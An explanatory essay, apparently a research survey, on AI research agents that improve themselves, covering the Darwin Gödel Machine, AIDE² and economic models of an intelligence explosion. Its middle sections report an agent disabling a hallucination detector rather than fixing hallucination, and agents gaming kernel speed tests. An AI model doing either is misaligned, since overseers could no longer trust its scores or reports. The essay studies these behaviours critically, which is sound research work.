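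The most original step came from examining failures. One agent noticed that its model often repeated itself endlessly in tests that made it always choose the most likely next word. During training, the model chose words with some randomness, so it rarely got stuck and never learned to avoid repetition. The agent changed the training so that the model always chose the most likely next word in a quarter of its answers. With this change and a new set of training problems, the score rose from 49.7 to 57.3, and the other three agents adopted the change within hours.

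Even so, progress slowed sharply. The best score reached 60 within the first day, then rose only about seven points over the next three days. The last six points cost about $8,000. In the first hour, all four agents chose the same public collection of reasoning examples as their main data source. They looked at only 43 of the 447 available datasets and never ran a controlled comparison between sources. One agent later tried a new line of models trained on other data but dropped it when it scored lower. By the fourth day, the agents were all refining and combining versions of the same model.

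The system built by Zhou and colleagues supports the claim that execution had been a bottleneck. They conclude that once execution is easy, the clearest limit is the variety of ideas the agents try.

### Telling the explanations apart

The experiment in which agents either continued or forgot is the best test of why a search has stalled, because both groups had the same model, task and best program. If the model had run out of useful knowledge, or there was no room left to improve on the task, the agents that forgot should have stalled too. Instead, they improved several times as much as the agents that continued, so the search had stalled at that point on that task because it was badly managed.

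Clearing an agent's history can't fix everything, however. Garikaparthi and colleagues looked at more than 20 runs on a task about learning new things without forgetting old ones, and all the agents proposed the same basic recipe under different names. The runs were separate, so no agent was influenced by another's history. The Athanor agents likewise chose the same data in their first hour, before they had much history to influence them. In both cases, the model's own tendencies narrowed the search from the start.

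An agent with such habits may still be capable of other ideas. The agents in *Auto-Research Arena* came up with many other ideas when their goal changed, and Opus found a physical approach to the power grid problem when its instructions pushed it to look for one. But a model can also lack the necessary knowledge or skill, which may be why newer models did so much better in the speedrun contest.

To find out whether the model or the task is limiting progress, researchers could repeat the forgetting until it stops helping, then continue from the same program with a stronger model or a hint from an expert. If the program then improves, the first model was the limit. If it doesn't, there may be little left to improve, but this is hard to establish because a breakthrough like Brunborg's in the speedrun can still come after many small gains.

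On present evidence, poor management explains many of the early plateaus. That is fairly good news for the prospect of AI systems finding more useful ideas, because starting a new session takes very few resources. But a new session only gives the model another chance to propose what it was already likely to propose. In these experiments, people also decided when the agents should forget, wrote the hourly checklists and chose the new goals, so the agents depended on others to notice that they were stuck and respond.

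## Research agents that rewrite their own code

A research agent is a program, so a coding agent could in principle write its own rules for when to forget its history or change direction. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 and AIDE² of 2026 both produced better agents by letting AI rewrite an agent's code. It's less clear whether these agents were also better at rewriting agents, which recursive self-improvement requires.

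### Weights and scaffolds

There are two ways to improve an agent. One is to change the weights of its language model, which are the parameters set by training. The other is to change the scaffold (or harness), meaning the code, prompts and tools around the model. The scaffold determines what the model reads at each step, what it can do, how many attempts it makes and which one it submits.

Changing a model's weights takes a lot of computing, but it can add knowledge or skills that the model lacked. A change to the scaffold is only a code edit, which anyone can undo, though it can only make better use of what the model can already do. Si and colleagues changed the weights by retraining their ideator on the results of its own ideas. The Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² change only the scaffold. Some newer systems do both. *ScienceBuddy* (Yang, 2026) describes one that improves the scaffold while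 the model stays fixed, then trains the model inside the improved scaffold.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In the 2000s, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change would help. Nobody can prove this for a real agent, because whether a change such as a new tool helps depends on the model and the task. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test in *Darwin Gödel Machine*.

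The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one simple coding agent, which runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing files or replacing them whole. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. The resulting agent takes a coding test and joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

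Zhang and colleagues ran this for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. On SWE-bench, where agents make changes to existing Python projects, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks, up from 20.0% for the first agent. That was about as good as the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's team had reproduced. On the full Polyglot benchmark, which has exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best agent had scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search, so picking the winner on a small test probably favoured a lucky agent, but the gain on the full benchmark is still large.

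The changes were sensible and fairly ordinary. The agents learned to view part of a file and to replace a piece of text instead of the whole file. They also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best. These features weren't specific to one test, since the agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score. The gain was smaller for the agent developed on Polyglot, which scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the first agent.

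### Runs without the archive or self-modification

Zhang and colleagues also ran two reduced versions of the system. One kept no archive and always modified its latest working agent. A bad change then made every later improvement harder, and this version did worse than the full one on both benchmarks. In the full version, two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored below their parents, in rounds 4 and 56, so a system that discarded every agent worse than its parent would have lost that lineage.

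In the other reduced version, the first agent made all the changes, and the improved agents only took the tests. This version improved at first, but its gains soon tapered off. The full version, in which improved agents rewrote the code, did better, which is direct evidence for recursion.

The first agent was a weak baseline, however, because it could only replace whole files, which presumably became more awkward as the later agents' code grew. So the comparison shows that a competent coding agent rewrites agents better than a very basic one, but not that the benefit continues once the agent is competent. The comparison is also hard to repeat, because a single SWE-bench run took about two weeks and was expensive. And the agents couldn't change the archive or the rule for choosing parents. Eurisko, by contrast, could edit its own control loop, but this only caused bugs.

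### Disabling the detector

Zhang and colleagues also tried to use the system to reduce hallucination, in which a model makes things up. *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026) reports that the system got around the hallucination detector. It tried to disable the detection instead of fixing the problem, which would have given a perfect score to an agent that still made things up. The coding results are more trustworthy because they carried over to a benchmark that the search had never used.

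### The two loops of AIDE²

Coding tests measure only part of what a research agent has to do. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) at the startup Weco AI scored agents on AI research tasks instead. Their system, AIDE², consists of one loop inside another.

In the inner loop, a research agent gets working code, a measurable goal and a fixed budget in dollars. It repeatedly edits the code and checks its score on public data until the budget runs out. Then it submits one of its solutions, which AIDE² scores on hidden data. The tasks include training models, writing algorithms for contest-style programming problems, and improving the scaffolds of other agents. The agent does each task several times, and its grade is its average hidden score over all the tasks.

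In the outer loop, another agent reads the code and grades of the earlier research agents and rewrites the best one. The new version does the same tasks with the same budget and replaces the old one only if its grade is higher. It can't win by using more resources, because the budget is fixed, or by fitting its solutions to the scores it sees, because the grading data are hidden.

The research agents ran on Gemini 3 Flash, which did about as well as more expensive models within these budgets. The outer loop ran on Claude Opus 4.7.

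In the main run, the agent in the outer loop never changed. It was Weco's commercial research agent, which people had spent two years developing, and it rewrote a stripped-down agent related to it. The improved agents did no rewriting. The same was true in the reduced version of the Darwin Gödel Machine, where the first agent made all the changes, but Weco's agent was much stronger than that one.

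### Seven improvements in 99 attempts

The main run lasted eight days and produced 99 rewrites. AIDE² accepted seven, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, and the best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's commercial agent had a grade of 0.749 on the same tasks. AIDE² accepted two rewrites in one additional run and four in another.

A series of accepted rewrites isn't strong evidence by itself. Suppose someone draws 100 numbers from a distribution that never changes. The second number has a 1 in 2 chance of being the highest so far, the third a 1 in 3 chance, and so on, so the expected number of new records after the first draw is

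$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\cdots+\frac{1}{100}\approx 4.2$$

The three AIDE² runs accepted an average of 4.3 rewrites. A search could accept about that many even if later rewrites were no better than early ones, or if all the agents were equally good and their grades differed only by luck.

Srikanth and colleagues compared four agents on benchmarks that had played no part in the selection, and the results rule out luck as the whole explanation. Higher scores are better on all of these benchmarks.

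| Held-out benchmark | Starting agent | Step 47 | Step 85 | Weco's commercial agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench, programming contests (contest rating) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench, machine learning competitions (percentile, from 0 to 1) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench, machine learning research code (improvement) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2, weather forecasting (gain in skill) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

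The weather result is the most surprising, because none of the selection tasks involved weather or physics. Both improved agents found nearly the same change to the forecasting model's numerical methods in all three of their runs. The starting agent and the commercial one each found something comparable at most once. So the improved agents were much more reliable, though this is only one task.

Most of the progress came in the first half of the run. On three of the four benchmarks, the agent from step 47 was already as good as the one from step 85, within the margin of error. Only the contest score clearly rose after step 47, and 70% of its gain had come by then.

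### Eight days against two years

Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), which covers results Weco first published in July, says the run beat two years of expert tuning in eight days. This is true of the best scores, but the comparison makes AIDE² look better than it is.

The final agent's lead over the commercial one is very clear only in programming contests. The stripped-down starting agent already matched the commercial one there, so two years of engineering seem to have added nothing for that kind of task. The final agent and the commercial one are tied on research code. In machine learning competitions, the final agent's lead is about as large as its uncertainty.

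The commercial agent also had to work as a product, with features and infrastructure that a benchmark doesn't measure. And because it did all the rewriting, the eight days of rewriting relied on the two years of work that had gone into it. This suggests that a good research agent, given a benchmark and enough computing power, can quickly produce a specialized agent that matches or beats it on that benchmark.

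### What the rewrites changed

The starting agent always built on its highest-scoring solution, so nearly everything it tried descended from one draft. The final agent chose among five strategies, such as cautious changes or aggressive rewrites. It favoured strategies that had done well or that it had seldom tried. Every five steps, it also took the best solution so far and developed it further with a different strategy.

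The other big change was to the prompts. The starting agent put the code and output of every earlier attempt into each prompt, so the prompts kept growing. The final agent uses a short summary instead, and adds recent error messages only if at least 15% of its attempts have had bugs. By the end of a run, its prompts were about seven times shorter on the machine learning competitions and about 50 times shorter on the programming contests and research code. The shorter prompts let it make more attempts for the same money.

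These changes closely resemble the remedies that Tan, Cai and their colleagues devised for agents that had stopped improving, which were to forget most of the history and branch off from the best solution. AIDE² found its versions without a person pointing out the problem. So a search over scaffolds can fix some of the bad management that causes early plateaus, although people still chose the tasks and budgets.

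The ideas that AIDE² rejected were mostly familiar too. Srikanth and colleagues matched them to published methods, including separate populations of solutions that occasionally mix, tournaments with a language model as judge, and restarts when progress stalls. Several rewrites chose the final answer by a vote among candidates, but AIDE² kept none of them, because the extra model calls used money that could have paid for more search.

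### Luck and false improvements

Hiding the data mattered because about a quarter of the graded rewrites that AIDE² rejected had beaten the current best on the public scores. If AIDE² had selected rewrites by those scores, it could have accepted many changes that didn't hold up on new data.

The hidden grade isn't fully reliable either. Several rejected rewrites fell short by 0.004 to 0.007, which is small compared with the variation between runs, so AIDE² probably threw out some good ideas. It could also accept a bad rewrite by luck, and every later rewrite would then build on it. The agents never saw the hidden data, but AIDE² used that data to choose among the rewrites, so the winning grades are probably a little too high.

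The final agent includes a rule meant to avoid solutions that scored high by luck, by penalizing those far from the middle of the top group. When Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule on the held-out runs, it never changed which solution the agent submitted. They can't tell which of the agent's other parts matter.

One change affected the scoring. On one task, a single failed test case made the hidden scoring program crash on all the others, and the final agent included a patch that prevented this. The patch was a legitimate repair, and Srikanth and colleagues point out that AIDE² fixed the fault instead of exploiting it. But such a repair can raise an agent's score without making it better at research. It also shows that the agent's code could affect how it was scored, which is risky in a system that selects agents by score.

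Srikanth and colleagues also checked whether the agents had become more likely to game their tests. They asked each agent to speed up kernels, small pieces of graphics-processor code, and measured each kernel alone and then inside a real training program. An agent counted as gaming the test if less than half of the speedup carried over to the training program or the kernel crashed. The rate of gaming fell from 55% for the starting agent to 39% at step 47 and 32% at step 85, compared with 39% for the commercial agent.

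The drop from the starting agent is encouraging, because AIDE² hadn't selected for it. The final agent's lead over the commercial one is about three of 38 cases, so it could easily be luck. Noqta gives somewhat different rates from July: 63% for the starting agent, 34% for the final one and 42% for the commercial one.

### Testing for recursion

Researchers can test whether an improved agent is better at making improvements by putting it in the outer loop and comparing it with the agent it replaced. Both agents need the same starting point and budget. Srikanth and colleagues call this the ignition test.

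Srikanth and colleagues had the agent from step 47 rewrite a copy of itself for 50 steps. For comparison, Weco's commercial agent rewrote the same starting agent for 50 steps, and each setup ran three times. The average final grades were 0.780 for the improved agent's runs and 0.782 for the commercial agent's. The improved agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps and the commercial agent after about 40, but the runs varied too much to establish that the improved agent was faster. The researchers call the result inconclusive. The six runs involved about 300 rewrites, three times as many as the main run, so a more precise test would be very expensive.

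The test shows that an AI-written agent can do the rewriting about as well as a good human-designed one. But there is no sign yet that the process speeds up. The step-47 agent was much better than the commercial agent at programming contests and weather forecasting, but it wasn't noticeably better at improving agents.

A possible reason is that much of the improved agent's advantage came from fitting more attempts into the same budget. In the ignition test, both agents got 50 steps regardless of cost. FML-Bench also limited steps instead of money, and there too the improved and commercial agents tied. If this explanation is right, the improved agent might do better in an outer loop with a fixed budget, at least if writing the proposals were a large part of the cost. In AIDE², writing them isn't a large part, since testing a rewrite costs much more than proposing it.

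Weco has its own scale for such results, which iCompaas' *RSI Lab* sets out.

| Level | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| 0, delegation | Improves itself without help, but more slowly than people would |
| 1, net positive | Improves itself more efficiently than people improve it by hand |
| 2, ignition | Becomes better at improving itself |
| 3, inflection | Makes progress that accelerates without a growing amount of effort |

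According to Noqta, Weco claims Level 1 for AIDE², not Level 2, and believes it is "not near an intelligence explosion". The Level 1 claim is reasonable if the commercial agent is a fair standard for human work, but the agent's role in the outer loop makes it hard to separate the AI's contribution from people's. According to iCompaas, Weco puts the Darwin Gödel Machine at Level 0, although its improved agents rewrote themselves and the improved agents in AIDE²'s main run did not. Level 1, the first level above delegation, depends on outperforming people, which a system can do without any recursion.

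Other researchers have tried to select more directly for the ability to improve. *Darwin Gödel Machine* assumes that a better coding agent will also be better at rewriting itself. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine instead judges an agent by how well its whole line of descendants performs. This could favour an agent with a mediocre score that tends to produce good successors. HyperAgents lets agents edit the procedure that generates the changes, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). Wen's survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) concludes that some systems have become better at producing later improvements in limited settings, but that no study has established reliably accelerating self-improvement.

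### The ceiling set by the model

A better scaffold can sometimes make up for a weaker model. Srikanth and colleagues ran the starting and final agents with different models and a budget of $20 per run. In programming contests, the final agent scored 1,858 with Gemini 3 Flash, while the starting agent scored 1,796 with the much stronger Claude Fable 5. Part of this gap may be due to runs in which the search ended early because the starting agent's prompts got too long for the model.

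In machine learning competitions, though, the new scaffold made no measurable difference to Fable 5's performance. A scaffold that helps a weak model manage its search may be less useful to a model that already does this well. If this is common, scaffold improvements will lose some of their value each time a better model comes out, and the search for better scaffolds will have to start again from a higher baseline.

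Changes to an agent's code may save money even if they don't make the agent more capable. *SoL-Pi* (Han, 2026) reports an automated search that kept four changes to a coding agent's scaffold. With GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, the new version did about as well as the old one on 51 tasks but cost about a third less. The savings could pay for more experiments.

AIDE² may have been near a ceiling by the end. The main run finished at 0.778, and the ignition test runs averaged about the same (0.780 and 0.782) whichever agent did the rewriting. This could reflect the limits of Gemini 3 Flash, the tasks or the budget, or the searches may have been too short to find the next big improvement. A fixed set of tests can also limit progress. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) says that improvement slows or stops once agents have learned everything the tests can distinguish, and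 describes an attempt to avoid this by changing the evaluator along with the agents.

A new model can improve an agent's performance without any more work on the scaffold. When Zhang and colleagues moved their best SWE-bench agent from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its score rose from 50.0% to 59.5%. The first agent, which had two basic tools, scored only 19.0% with the newer model, so the new scaffold was necessary to benefit from it. But Anthropic trained the newer model, and the agents' changes to their own code played no part in that training.

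## How quickly ideas must come for progress to continue

Even a productive AI researcher might not keep progress going if ideas get harder to find faster than it gets better at finding them. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb compared how fast several fields progressed with how much research people did in them. In their best-known example, the density of computer chips doubled about every two years for decades, but keeping up that pace eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Cunningham and colleagues cite the study as evidence that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has needed more and more research.

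People who looked only at the chips would have missed this, because the industry kept hiring. AI progress may look steady for the same reason. Staff at the leading companies has recently grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's supply of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. Neither can grow that fast forever, so it matters whether AI can do the extra research itself.

### The growth equation

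Let $A$ be the level of technology. For AI, this usually means algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a given result takes half as much training compute. Let $R$ be research input, the amount of effective research going on. A standard model of growth, which the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, is then

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = c\,A^{-b}R^{k}$$

The left side is the growth rate of $A$, and $c$ is a constant. The exponent $b$ sets how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances, and $k$ sets how much extra research speeds up that growth. If $b$ is 1 and research input stays the same, each doubling of $A$ takes twice as long as the last. To keep the pace steady, research input has to grow by a factor of $2^{b/k}$ per doubling. With $b = 1$ and $k = 0.5$, it has to quadruple each time.

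In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones asked what would happen if AI automated the production of ideas as well as goods. Suppose an AI system can fully replace a human researcher. When its algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many copies, so $R$ grows in proportion to $A$. The growth rate is then proportional to $A^{k-b}$, and each doubling takes $2^{b-k}$ times as long as the last. Progress speeds up if $k$ is greater than $b$ and slows if $k$ is smaller.

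| $k$, with $b = 1$ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling, if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 23 years |
| 1.0 | The same | 1 year |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times | 3.4 months |

Ideas get harder to find at the same rate in all three rows. Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find therefore doesn't show that progress will stall, because research input may grow fast enough to make up for it. The ratio $k/b$ corresponds to the multiplication factor in Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor, and the threshold is again one.

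With $k = 1.2$, doubling the research would more than double the pace. Economists usually assume that $k$ is at most 1, because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. Progress could still speed up if $b$ were small enough. With $b = 0.5$ and $k = 0.6$, for example, each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last.

Taken literally, the last row of the table also means that AI would become infinitely efficient within 7.7 years, since that is what the doubling times add up to. But the equation leaves out the time each trip around the loop takes, such as the time to train a new model. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can't shoot up to infinity unless this time rapidly approaches zero, and that growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth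 and Davidson, 2025) also considers whether training time could become the bottleneck. So $k > b$ is a condition for progress to speed up, but it isn't enough for an explosion.

### Experiments need compute

So far $R$ has included only labour, but AI researchers also need experiment compute, the computing power used to test ideas. According to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs.

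A simple way to include this is to set $R = L^{0.55}C^{0.45}$, where $L$ is research labour, $C$ is experiment compute, and the exponents are only illustrative. If AI makes $L$ grow in proportion to $A$ while $C$ stays fixed, then with $k = 1.2$, $R^k$ grows as $A^{0.66}$. With $b = 1$, each doubling of $A$ takes $2^{0.34}$, or about 1.27, times as long as the last. The same $k$ made progress speed up when labour was the only input. With compute fixed, progress would speed up only if $k$ were above about 1.8.

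This formula also contains an assumption about how easily labour can replace compute. Researchers with little compute can think harder about which experiment to run, or test an idea on a small model and extrapolate. But they may eventually have to try the idea at full scale, which more thinking can't replace. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, but if it is below 1, the scarce input limits progress however plentiful the other is.

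In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out when progress speeds up in each case, assuming that compute is fixed and AI can fully replace human researchers. The table states their conditions in terms of $b$ and $k$, and its middle column applies their formula with the weights of 0.55 and 0.45.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research input with 100 times the labour and the same compute | When progress keeps speeding up |
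|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35 times as much | If $k > b$ |
| 1 | 13 times as much | If $0.55k > b$ |
| 0.5 | 2.2 times as much | Only if $b < 0$ |

In the bottom row, even unlimited labour would raise research input only 2.2-fold. Progress could then keep speeding up only if $b$ were negative, meaning that ideas got easier to find as technology advanced. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

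### One set of data, two answers

The best way to measure the elasticity would be to give research teams random amounts of staff and compute, but this would be very expensive, so Whitfill and Wu used prices instead. Compute has become much cheaper relative to wages. If companies responded by buying so much compute that wages became a smaller share of their spending, compute was probably replacing labour.

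The data were 27 yearly observations covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek at various times from 2014 to 2024. The estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and compute was 2.58, so the two seemed to replace each other easily.

Another version of the analysis replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its leading models. As the models grew, the cost of each experiment rose faster than wages, but companies spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as one would expect if staff couldn't replace them. The estimated elasticity of substitution between staff and experiments was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would achieve nothing.

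The data are too weak to decide between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this assumption means that the number of full-size experiments a company could run never changed. The staff figures also don't separate researchers from other employees, and some of the wage figures come from job advertisements.

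The choice depends partly on how large an experiment has to be. A more efficient training method reduces the compute needed to test ideas on a model of a given ability. If such tests were enough, effective experiment compute would grow along with $A$, and the bottleneck would largely disappear. But a test at the scale of the latest model uses as much compute as training that model, however efficient the method is. AI could also ease the bottleneck by getting steadily better at predicting large-scale results from small tests.

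Each version is probably right about some kinds of work. Labour can achieve a lot in making code faster, because checking the result doesn't need a large training run. Small tests are much less reliable for new optimizers and network designs, so the second version seems more accurate for these.

Compute doesn't have to stay fixed, because better AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips. If $C$ also grew in proportion to $A$, each doubling in the example would again take 0.87 times as long as the last. But factories, power stations and investment would then have to keep pace with improvements in the algorithms.

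### Estimates for AI software

In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho studied whether the returns to research are high enough for runaway growth, using the condition for easy substitution, $k > b$. According to Whitfill and Wu's summary of the results, $k$ may well exceed $b$ for software, but the evidence is imperfect and varies by field.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate the strength of the whole loop in AI development. They multiply three numbers, and progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is above 1:

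1. The return to research, $k/b$. When progress is steady, this equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. They assume that both have tripled each year, which gives a return of 1.
2. The extra research that a more capable model makes possible. This is the least certain of the three.
3. The extra capability that comes from more efficient training. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks, a tripling of efficiency should add about seven points.

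Together, the first and third numbers give the threshold of about 15% more productive research per point on the index. The actual gain of about 9% per point comes from comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff had estimated a fourfold gain in productivity in a survey. Cunningham and colleagues spread that gain over the 16 points, assuming that the older model hadn't sped up research at all.

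The conclusion that the loop is too weak depends heavily on these numbers. The calculation assumes that efficiency has tripled each year, but another estimate on the researchers' list is a tenfold increase. If efficiency rose tenfold a year while research input still tripled, the return to research would rise to 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, so the loop would already be strong enough. On the other hand, the researchers think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. In another survey, technical workers in general reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, or about 2% to 4% per point.

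*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two ways AI can help research. A more capable system can do tasks that only people could do before, while a more efficient one can use the same compute to do more of the tasks that are already automated. In this model, both have to improve fast enough, because progress in one can't make up for slow progress in the other. For example, a million AI programmers are of limited use if a few people still have to make every decision about what to program.

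Tadepalli estimates that capability is probably improving fast enough and that efficiency is almost exactly at the threshold. In simulations that held human labour and compute fixed, acceleration sustained itself 49% of the time. The largest source of uncertainty in the outcome was the growth of efficiency, which accounted for 45% of it. Tadepalli leaves out the possibility that a shortage of compute for experiments or training holds research back, which would make the chance of self-sustaining acceleration lower than 49%.

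### When better algorithms need bigger computers

These models treat efficiency as a single number, as if a better method helped small and large training runs equally. Gundlach and colleagues found that the biggest gains depended on scale. Other researchers had estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of about 3,360 times at the scale of a large 2023 model, but put the gain at perhaps 20 times for a tiny training run of $10^{16}$ operations. The smaller gain is less than the 32-fold improvement Moore's law would have brought in hardware over a decade.

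The apparent speed of progress therefore depends on the comparison. Suppose a series of models uses the same design, a mixture of experts, in which only part of the network works on each word, and only the amount of compute grows from one model to the next. These models seem to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with the networks that came before the Transformer, but they show no progress when compared with ordinary Transformers, because they are always about twice as efficient.

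If much of the past growth in $A$ really came from growth in compute, AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips would probably progress more slowly than the historical record suggests. They might also overlook ideas that look modest in small tests, as the Transformer did, or that even look harmful.

Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals $\min(A, T) \times T$, where $T$ is training compute. Once $A$ exceeds $T$, better algorithms make no difference until training compute grows. But they also offer a more hopeful explanation for the pattern. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, so researchers had good reason to look for methods that work well at large scale. With a fixed supply of compute, people or AI systems might look for different methods and find them. Nobody has yet tested this at the leading companies, where compute has kept growing.

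Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their figures for large models from experiments on models with fewer than 30 million parameters. Their study covers methods only up to 2023, so it leaves out the training of reasoning models, which has since brought large gains.

### Naam's case against an explosion

Ramez Naam, a science fiction writer and futurist known for his early predictions about solar power, uses this kind of calculation in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) to argue that the loop of AI improving AI would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology. He also says that better data are needed and that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

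Naam credits his chart of the loop to the model of Cunningham and colleagues, but their own figures of 15% and 9% imply that the loop would have to be less than twice as strong as it is now. Most of the difference could come from different estimates of how much AI helps researchers now. If the gain since early 2025 is a factor of 1.4 to 2, as in the survey of technical workers, the loop would have to be about 3.6 to 7.3 times stronger, which overlaps with Naam's range of five to ten times. If efficiency has grown tenfold a year, though, these figures fall by about half. Naam's estimate is therefore defensible with cautious inputs, but the data also allow much smaller numbers.

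Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarizes Naam's other arguments. Naam argues that AI can still automate only short pieces of the research process, that each gain in capability should speed up research by less than the one before, and that faster progress will take exponentially more money and compute. Naam also sees no sign yet that progress is accelerating.

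The second and third arguments are versions of the claim that ideas get harder to find. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a similar conclusion from spending data showing that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last. This is probably happening, but costs would also rise if $k$ were 1.2 and progress were speeding up. Progress depends on whether AI adds research input faster than costs rise.

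The fourth argument has held up less well. In November 2026 METR, an organization that tests AI systems, concluded that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic. Garicano and Imas also find that progress has accelerated, though they consider an explosion unlikely. Progress can accelerate without an explosion because a company can speed up for a while by adding researchers, chips and AI all at once. A self-sustaining acceleration would have to continue even if the company stopped adding researchers and chips.

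Naam also argues that better AI may be necessary just to maintain the current pace. Suppose $b$ is 1 and $k$ is 0.5, so each doubling of efficiency requires four times the research input. If hiring and new chips can only double that input, AI has to supply the other factor of two. AI would then contribute as much as all the new staff and chips together, and progress would be no faster than before.

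Smith is agnostic about an explosion and doubts that it should be at the centre of the debate. In his introduction to Naam's article, he points out that AI is improving so fast that it will probably become far better than people at most things even without one.

### Lambert's case for friction

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about how companies train language models, argues that recursive self-improvement depends on three assumptions: models can keep producing better models, each generation brings a bigger improvement than the last, and the process doesn't lose efficiency. He expects AI to become central to its own development but thinks all three assumptions will break down. He calls the result "lossy self-improvement" and expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

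Lambert argues that AI research is easiest to automate when it has one narrow target. For example, an agent can lower a model's prediction error, but people don't always find a model with lower error more useful. Leading researchers have to make many ideas work together without making the model worse at anything important. Lambert thinks over 90% of the difficulty in post-training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance. The overlap between gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured is a simple example of how much benefit can be lost when researchers combine ideas.

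He also expects more repetition and waste as companies add more agents, which would mean a low $k$ in the growth equation. Cunningham and colleagues report that METR has some evidence for this from the nanoGPT speedrun. Agents found cheap improvements at first, but their results roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Paying people cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speedup, and the returns to that spending fell much more slowly. However, the agents' curve comes from a single run. Tan and colleagues also found that agents at a plateau often improve again after losing their memory, so better-managed agents might do better.

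A weaker part of the case is the "complexity brake", Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's argument that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. The passage Lambert quotes cites as evidence a peak in patents per thousand people between 1850 and 1900. But a count of patents doesn't measure how much they improved technology, which advanced enormously after 1900. At most, the peak shows that $b$ is greater than zero.

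Whether progress looks linear also depends on the measure. If each tripling of efficiency adds seven points to Epoch's index, exponential growth in efficiency produces a straight line on the index. Lambert's forecast could therefore be right by one measure and wrong by another.

Patel has replied to similar objections from other critics. He agrees that current models are narrow, and that their limited ability to learn on the job makes them less productive. But he points out that GPT-6 is also narrow, and it does almost everything far better than GPT-3 did. He expects AI that is good at machine learning research to make as much progress in a single year as there was between those two models. He also argues that machine learning researchers can improve training data without being experts in anything else, so AI systems should be able to do it too.

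The experiment by Zhou and colleagues provides some evidence that gains from such research carry over to other tasks, since the model their agents were improving also got much better at tasks the agents didn't know about. But that model had only been pre-trained, so the agents had plenty of ordinary work to do. Lambert's objection is mostly about improving models that are already very good, and the agents' progress slowed sharply as their model's performance approached that of the developer's version.

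Cunningham and colleagues describe a possibility between these two views, which they call a growth spurt. Suppose that AI can improve only one of two parts of the training process, and that each part uses half of the compute. Progress will be rapid at first, but even if the first part eventually needs no compute, training will still need half as much as before. To go further, AI has to become able to improve the other part too. They expect AI to help most with work that takes few resources to check, such as making models run faster, and least with new network designs.

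## Whether AI is speeding up research at the AI companies

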